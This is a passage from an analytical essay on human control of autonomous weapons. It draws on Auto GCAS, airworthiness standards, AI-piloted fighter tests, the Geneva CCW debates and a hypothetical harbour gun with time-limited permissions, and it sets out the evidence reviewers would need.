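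Auto GCAS uses GPS and a digital terrain map. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. The pilot keeps control until that path is about to come within a set distance of the ground, when the system takes over and carries out the manoeuvre. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, says the recovery starts "at the last instant". The pilot can interrupt the recovery by holding down a switch on the control stick, and regains control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

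The late start limits false activations. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that interfered. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. Air Combat Command's rule for the second aim is that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. An alert pilot would normally pull up before the automatic recovery begins. Symbols on the pilot's display also move together as that moment approaches, giving the pilot a chance to act first.

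Starting the recovery late leaves less room for error in the map or the measured position. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from ground collisions.

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. In May 2016 a foreign trainee lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the system rolled his aircraft upright and pulled it out of its dive. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the trainee's later visit to the squadron that tested the system.

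AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, probably because its count is more recent. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. On either count, the number of people saved has exceeded the forecast. However, AFRL and Lockheed Martin both helped create the system, and their totals do not show how often it activated needlessly.

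Even with that gap, the case for giving Auto GCAS authority over the pilot is strong. A needless pull-up usually wastes a few seconds and spoils a manoeuvre, while failing to act would kill the pilot. Sensors and a map can usually establish whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An unconscious pilot cannot approve the recovery, so requiring human permission would defeat the system's purpose.

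Blocking the harbour gun's shots while a boat is below would be a similar safeguard. The case for letting a machine start an attack is weaker, because nobody can reverse a wrong shot, and height and speed don't determine whether a target is lawful.

### Military aircraft and AI pilots

Military authorities certify their own aircraft and borrow heavily from civil practice. The Pentagon's handbook MIL-HDBK-516C lists airworthiness criteria, with standards and methods for showing that an aircraft meets them. The criteria cover structures, engines, flight controls, software and the carriage of weapons. Officials select and adapt them for each aircraft. A programme can use evidence prepared under DO-178C to help show that its software meets the criteria.

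NATO's STANAG 4671 sets airworthiness requirements for fixed-wing drones that weigh between 150 and 20,000 kg and share airspace with other aircraft. As in civil certification, the more severe a failure would be, the rarer it must be. Because nobody is on board, the main concern is a crash that kills people on the ground. The guidance allows about one catastrophic failure per million flight hours, which is a thousand times looser than the airliner target. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take three million failure-free hours.

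The NATO standard does not cover the release of weapons or flight in which the crew cannot predict the drone's actions. A drone that flies a stored route fits the standard much better than one that generates its own combat manoeuvres.

The US Air Force has tested AI pilots of the second kind on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In September 2023, AI software flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a closing speed of about 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over but did not need to during the dogfights. Neither aircraft fired live weapons.

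Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Certifying each version under DO-178C at that pace would have been impractical, so the testers relied on simulation, flight limits and the safety pilots. This is a sensible way to run an experiment, but it provides little evidence about how often the software would fail in service. Even if one unchanged version had flown all 21 flights without a safety pilot taking over, the true rate could still be more than one takeover in every eight flights.

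Uncrewed combat aircraft have no safety pilot on board. The Air Force's two prototype Collaborative Combat Aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. They are meant to accompany crewed fighters and carry missiles. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28, a similar uncrewed aircraft, shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile. A person can supervise these aircraft from a distance, but the radio link may fail, so more of the safety case depends on automatic limits and on what the aircraft does when it is out of contact.

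Anduril called the YFQ-44A's first flight "semi-autonomous" because an operator supervised the aircraft but did not steer it by hand. In US weapons policy, the same word means that a person has selected the target. An aircraft can therefore fly itself and still be a semi-autonomous weapon, and a remotely piloted aircraft could carry a missile that selects its own targets. Air Force officials have said that people will decide when these aircraft use their weapons, but an airworthiness certificate does not enforce this.

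### What airworthiness leaves out

Airworthiness concerns whether an aircraft can fly without unacceptable danger to people on board, in other aircraft or on the ground. For weapons, certifiers check, for example, whether a missile separates cleanly from the wing and whether an electrical fault could release it. They do not assess whether what the missile hits is a lawful target.

If an uncrewed aircraft flew perfectly, released its missile on command and destroyed a school that its software had labelled a barracks, every function covered by its airworthiness certificate might have worked. The mislabelling would fall under the weapons review, the operational tests and the commander's duty to verify the target.

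A run-time assurance monitor can enforce an operating envelope that an officer has set, and engineers can verify that it does. But it cannot make the remaining legal judgements, such as whether a truck is being used by soldiers or by a fleeing family. If engineers added a second classifier to judge the truck, certifiers would have to verify that classifier too, and it would have the same problems as the first.

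## Can graded authority satisfy a requirement of human control?

A graded design can satisfy most accounts of human control when the harbour gun fires at drones over empty water. Near crewed boats, it can satisfy them only if a person judges each shot, because boats move and an officer's knowledge of their positions is out of date within seconds.

### The design against four sets of demands

The table compares six parts of a graded design with the Geneva draft of December 2025, the American directive on autonomous weapons, the safety standard MIL-STD-882E and EASA's levels for AI in aviation. "Met" means that a well-built version of the part would meet the document's requirement. "Partly met" means that the design team would need something more, and "not addressed" means that the document has no corresponding requirement. The marks are inferences from the documents' wording, not official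 findings.

| Part of the design | Geneva draft | US directive | MIL-STD-882E | EASA's levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Met: it limits targets, area, duration and engagements | Met: it keeps engagements within the intended time and area | Partly met: it reduces hazards, but lethal software still needs analysis | Partly met: tests must show good performance within the stated conditions |
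| Permission by class of action | Partly met: a human must also assess the legal obligations | Partly met: officials must still find the level of judgment appropriate | Partly met: the riskiest mode decides how much analysis shared code needs | Partly met: each level of authority needs its own evidence |
| Escalation | Partly met: someone in the chain of command must have the information to assess the case | Met: a weapon that can't keep to its limits must stop or ask the operator | Partly met: it counts only if the person has time to act | Partly met: the alert must come early enough for the person to step in |
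| Expiry | Met: it limits duration and can serve as self-deactivation | Met: it helps to end engagements when the commander intends | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Revocation | Met: people can deactivate the weapon | Met: an operator can stop a supervised weapon in time | Partly met: it can lower the estimated risk, but a veto doesn't reduce the analysis of lethal software | Met: a person can override the system |
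| Log | Partly met: states must also investigate and report incidents | Partly met: staff must also monitor the weapon for changes | Not addressed: engineers must track hazards, not orders and shots | Met: the records help to explain what the system did |

The design does well where a document calls for limits or a way to stop the weapon, but less well where it calls for evidence or a legal assessment, which no feature of the gun can supply. The documents also have different gaps. For example, a team that worked only from MIL-STD-882E could analyse the gun thoroughly and still give it permissions that never expire.

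Delegates in Geneva disagreed about whether the measures in their text are compulsory. In the expert group's last week of talks, the ICRC said every autonomous weapon needed all of them, though the details would vary. Canada and Israel treated them as options that depend on the circumstances, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. If the measures are optional, a state could leave out several parts of the design and still follow the text.

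The chair's revised wording that week also omitted the limit on the number of engagements. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it, but wanted the explicit limit back because it would make a commander reauthorise the weapon after a set number of attacks. An officer who gives the harbour gun a five-minute permission against ten drones has ten engagements in mind, but at three seconds per drone the gun has time for 100. A cap of 15 would allow for several misses before the gun needed new authorisation.

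### The harbour gun over empty water and near boats

Suppose the harbour authority has closed the water under the gun's field of fire, and an officer sees ten attack drones approaching. The officer lets the gun select drones itself for five minutes while an operator watches. Now suppose crewed fishing boats are working in the same area. The permissions described earlier would stop the gun from selecting its own targets there, so the third column below assumes somebody has removed that restriction. The last column follows the original design, in which the duty officer orders each shot while watching live video.

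| Account of control | Gun selects drones over empty water | Gun selects drones near boats | Officer orders each shot near boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36's three requirements | Passes: the officer knows the area, the targets and the likely effects | Fails: the officer's information about the boats is out of date | Passes if the camera shows every boat in danger |
| Horowitz and Scharre's three components | Passes if testing and training are adequate | Fails: the officer can't know that each shot will be lawful | Passes on the same conditions |
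| Sharkey's levels | Fails: the program selects the targets | Fails: the program selects the targets | Doubtful: the officer may have no time to deliberate |
| Boulanin and colleagues' three kinds of limit | Passes: closing the water makes up for limited supervision | Fails: nothing keeps civilians away | Probably passes: human judgement makes up for the missing barrier |
| Tracking and tracing | Passes while the sensors work as the officer expects | Fails on tracking: the gun ignores the danger to boats | Passes if the officer understands the gun |
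| Appropriate human judgment | Passes | Unclear: the policy doesn't settle how much judgment boats call for | Passes |
| Context-appropriate human involvement | Passes | Doubtful: the ministry would have to justify less involvement where civilians are present | Passes |
| Meaningful human command | Passes if the commander rehearsed the attack | Doubtful: nobody can anticipate every boat's movements | Passes |

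The facts that make an attack lawful are stable over empty water. An attack drone is a military objective by its nature, so its status won't change within minutes, and there are no civilians for stray rounds to hit. Only Sharkey's account rules the gun out here. Amoroso and Tamburrini's more flexible version could allow it, because the gun would be used to defend against an incoming attack. These conclusions depend on the water being empty. A radar that misses swimmers and canoes can't establish that, so the harbour authority would also need patrols or a barrier.

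A five-minute permission is too long near boats. A ferry moving at 10 metres per second covers 3 km in that time, farther than the range at which the gun detects drones. A duty officer's order lapses after ten seconds, in which the ferry covers only 100 metres. The officer can leave a margin for that movement, but can't predict which boats will be in danger five minutes later.

Requiring a person to judge each shot also limits how many drones the gun can stop. Suppose the duty officer needs eight seconds to check a drone and the boats beneath it, and checks the next drone while the gun is firing. Five drones would take (5 × 8) + 3 = 43 seconds. A sixth would bring the total to 51, one second more than the time available, so half of the ten drones would get through. Stopping boat traffic during an alert is therefore better than relying on a faster officer.

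A boat could also be the target. If raiders had borrowed a fishing boat, the gun could recognise the boat correctly and still sink it after the raiders had left. The gun should therefore never have permission to select boats as targets.

### Are limits set in advance a form of control?

In 2025 the chair of the Geneva talks asked delegates whether people could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before a system selects and engages a target (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). Delegates still disagreed on this in September 2026.

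Britain's delegate argued that the law requires people to judge an attack's expected effects. Armed forces then apply that judgement through "measures of control" on the weapon, its surroundings and how they use it. Focusing on a single moment in the weapon's life could overlook earlier measures. Pakistan's delegate summarised the similar American position as allowing people to give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. Israel went further and opposed wording that might require a human determination for each specific use.

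A good practical argument for setting limits in advance is that an officer can consult lawyers, charts and test reports while planning, whereas an operator during an attack has only a few seconds and a classifier's label to go on. Devitt observes that training can speed up rule-of-thumb decisions but not reflective ones, so people have to do their careful reasoning beforehand.

The opposing view is that a person must judge the particular attack. Article 36's original phrase, control "over individual attacks", expresses this most directly. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) supports this view by arguing that responsibility is possible only where people have meaningful control. An officer who doesn't know which drone the gun will hit, or what will be beneath that drone, can't answer for the shot in the same way as someone who chose it.

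Campaigners are less strict about timing than this argument suggests. Human Rights Watch told the Geneva group in September that human control includes limits on area, time and number of engagements, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. It did not ask for a human decision before every shot. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Such rules could permit the harbour gun to select drones over empty water.

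Both sides accept that people must make the legal judgement, and neither requires constant human control of the weapon. They disagree about whether judging a type of attack under stated conditions counts as judging every attack that meets those conditions. If it does, a carefully defined permission is itself a form of human control; otherwise, a person must also be able to reconsider when the facts change and make the weapon act on the new decision.

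Delegates' reactions to the chair's wording depended on where they stood in this disagreement. Under his draft, people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use will comply with the law. Pakistan objected that a commander could satisfy the text by making this determination in good faith, even with no ability to constrain what the weapon then did. Ireland proposed adding that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system operates. Singapore thought this impossible for air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the Irish wording required only that people be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one, not that they have constant control.

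Norway has the stronger argument. Its delegate pointed out that Article 57 requires constant care, and therefore reassessment as circumstances change. An officer who learns that a ferry has entered the sector can't meet that duty by citing a decision made at dusk. States generally interpret these duties as requiring only what is feasible, which answers part of Singapore's concern. But feasibility depends partly on the weapon's design, so a navy that chose a gun with no stop control can hardly argue later that stopping it was not feasible.

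Limits set in advance therefore amount to control when the facts that decide whether to fire are unlikely to change while the permission lasts, or when the gun can reliably detect a change and hold fire. They are not enough when a person would notice something important that the gun can't detect, such as a fisherman in the water beside an overturned boat.

### Four objections to graded authority

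Limits may loosen once people have to work with them. If the threat of attack lasted all night, officers would have to approve a five-minute permission 96 times over an eight-hour watch. After a few quiet nights, they would probably approve it without checking, and somebody would suggest an eight-hour permission instead. The Geneva measures would not prevent this, because they set no maximum duration.

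Designers can make permissions harder to loosen. The software could let a gun crew shorten a permission but not extend it beyond a maximum set by a higher command. A supervisor could also see from the log that officers had approved all 96 requests, which would suggest that approval had become a formality. These measures help prevent gradual loosening, but they don't stop the higher command from raising the maximum in a crisis, when the military reasons to do so would be strongest.

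A lost link creates a different danger, because the machine may go on acting under the last permission it received. An expiry time on each permission limits this danger, but a gun that lost its link at the start of a five-minute permission could still fire at 100 objects. In the harbour design, the gun avoids this by holding fire when the link fails, so the console must send it a regular signal to show that the link is working. If the gun treated the link as broken after two seconds without a signal, it might begin one more burst before stopping.

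Eide and Holt propose a fuller sequence for civilian robots in difficulty, in which the robot secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. A patrol drone could do most of this, but a missile in flight can't withdraw and wait. Where loss of contact is normal, the officer has to assume that permission can't be revoked after launch and judge the whole flight in advance.

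Machines that were approved separately can also cause harm together that nobody foresaw. Suppose three harbour guns each have permission to jam drones' signals for 60 seconds. If they jam one after another, nearby boats could lose satellite navigation for three minutes, even though each gun stayed within its limit. The number of pairs that might interfere with each other grows faster than the number of machines, from three pairs among three guns to 190 among 20 drones. One system's defensive action can trigger another's, as when the Phalanx gun fired at another ship's chaff in 1991.

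An officer could give permissions to the group as a whole, with a shared limit on jamming time and engagements. This would solve the jamming problem but would not reveal interactions that nobody had thought of. Devitt suggests testing swarms in simulation against many risks, then showing people the varied results so they can write guidance, but recognises that limits agreed in advance may not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly. This objection is the hardest of the four to answer for large swarms, but it is much less serious for three fixed guns whose fields of fire engineers can draw on a chart.

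Finally, people may blame an operator who never had the power to prevent an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes this problem. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of its cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Many accounts stressed the operators' errors, although a control-room light had shown only that a valve had been signalled to close, not whether it had closed.

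An operator with four seconds to approve each drone could also be blamed for mistakes they had little power to prevent. A graded design can help if people are held responsible for what they control, including whoever set the four-second limit. Trials can show whether blaming the operator is fair. If most trained operators make the same mistake with the same display and time limit, the main fault lies with the people who approved the arrangement.

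The log could make the problem worse. An entry showing that the operator approved a shot at 03:02 makes that person easy to blame unless it also records what the screen showed, how long the operator had to decide and who had granted the permission. Even with a complete record, a navy might discipline the wrong people.

### What a design team should bring to a reviewer

Researchers have begun to turn human control into engineering requirements. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, derive four properties from the idea of tracking and tracing:

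- The system has an explicitly defined range of morally significant situations in which it may operate.
- People and machines have compatible pictures of the situation.
- Each person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
- Clear links connect the machine's actions to people who know that they are responsible.

For the harbour gun, these properties correspond roughly to the operating envelope, the operator's display, timed trials and named approvers. The paper's examples are automated vehicles and hiring software, so it does not show that the properties are enough for a weapon.

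Wei and Shu propose, specifically for military AI, that people must be able to reject a model's output and see which model, data and rules produced it. A reviewer could check both requirements at the harbour. The framework also bans letting a model trigger force, so the weapon would not be allowed to select its own targets even over empty water. Neither paper reports a trial on a weapon or sets a pass mark for lethal force.

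UNIDIR has taken a more practical approach in a field manual it previewed in March 2026. According to UNODA, the manual sets out realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with questions to guide the legal analysis of each. Engineers could turn such scenarios into test cases, so that lawyers and testers would examine the same situations.

For the harbour gun, a reviewer should expect at least the following evidence.

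| Evidence | What it should contain | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Every known way the gun could harm people in each mode, and the safeguard against it | It treats each gun separately and ignores their combined effects |
| Envelope tests | Attempts to make the gun fire outside its sector, hours, target types and engagement limit, including with jammed navigation or a wrong clock | Every test stays well inside the limits |
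| Timed operator trials | The time from the first sign of a mistake to the stop command, in realistic attacks with unannounced false targets | The operators knew that a false target was coming |
| Link-loss tests | What the gun does when the link fails, slows down or returns, at each stage of an engagement | The team tested only a complete break |
| Change control | Each software version, the person who approved it and the tests the team repeated | A retrained classifier relies on the old version's results |
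| Named approvers | A person for each permission who has the authority to refuse it and enough information to judge it | One junior operator's name appears beside every permission |

A slow link should be tested separately from a broken one because it can be more misleading. If the camera picture reaches the duty officer five seconds late, a ferry moving at 10 metres per second is 50 metres from where it appears. The picture would look live, and the officer could order a shot that endangered the ferry. Each picture should carry a time stamp, and the gun should reject orders based on an old one.

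A team needs 59 consecutive successful operator trials to show with 95 per cent confidence that operators stop at least 95 per cent of wrong shots. The trials should involve many operators, including tired ones, because 59 successes by one talented operator would be evidence about only that person.

Trials over closed water would also provide little evidence about firing near boats. Eide and Holt do not let evidence from an easier environment support a permission in a harder one, and weapons reviewers would benefit from adopting the same rule.

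### Proof of reliability and proof of lawful use

Most of this evidence concerns reliability, but lawful use depends on what people decided on a particular occasion, with the information they had. A perfectly reliable gun can carry out an unlawful order, and a gun may malfunction and kill a civilian during an attack that the officer had good reason to consider lawful.

Reliability still matters to the legal decision, because an officer can't anticipate the effects of a gun with an unknown error rate. But test results can't replace the officer's own weighing of civilian risk against military advantage.

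A weapons review can likewise establish only that the navy could use the gun lawfully in the expected conditions. To show afterwards that the navy did use it lawfully, investigators would need to know which permission was in force, who granted it and why, and what that person knew about the boats. According to Israel's delegate, the United States proposed during the Geneva talks that people should weigh the relevant factors in good faith, using information reasonably available at the time. If the log contained only the gun's detections and shots, investigators could prove that the software had followed its permission, but not that the officer had a sound reason for granting it.
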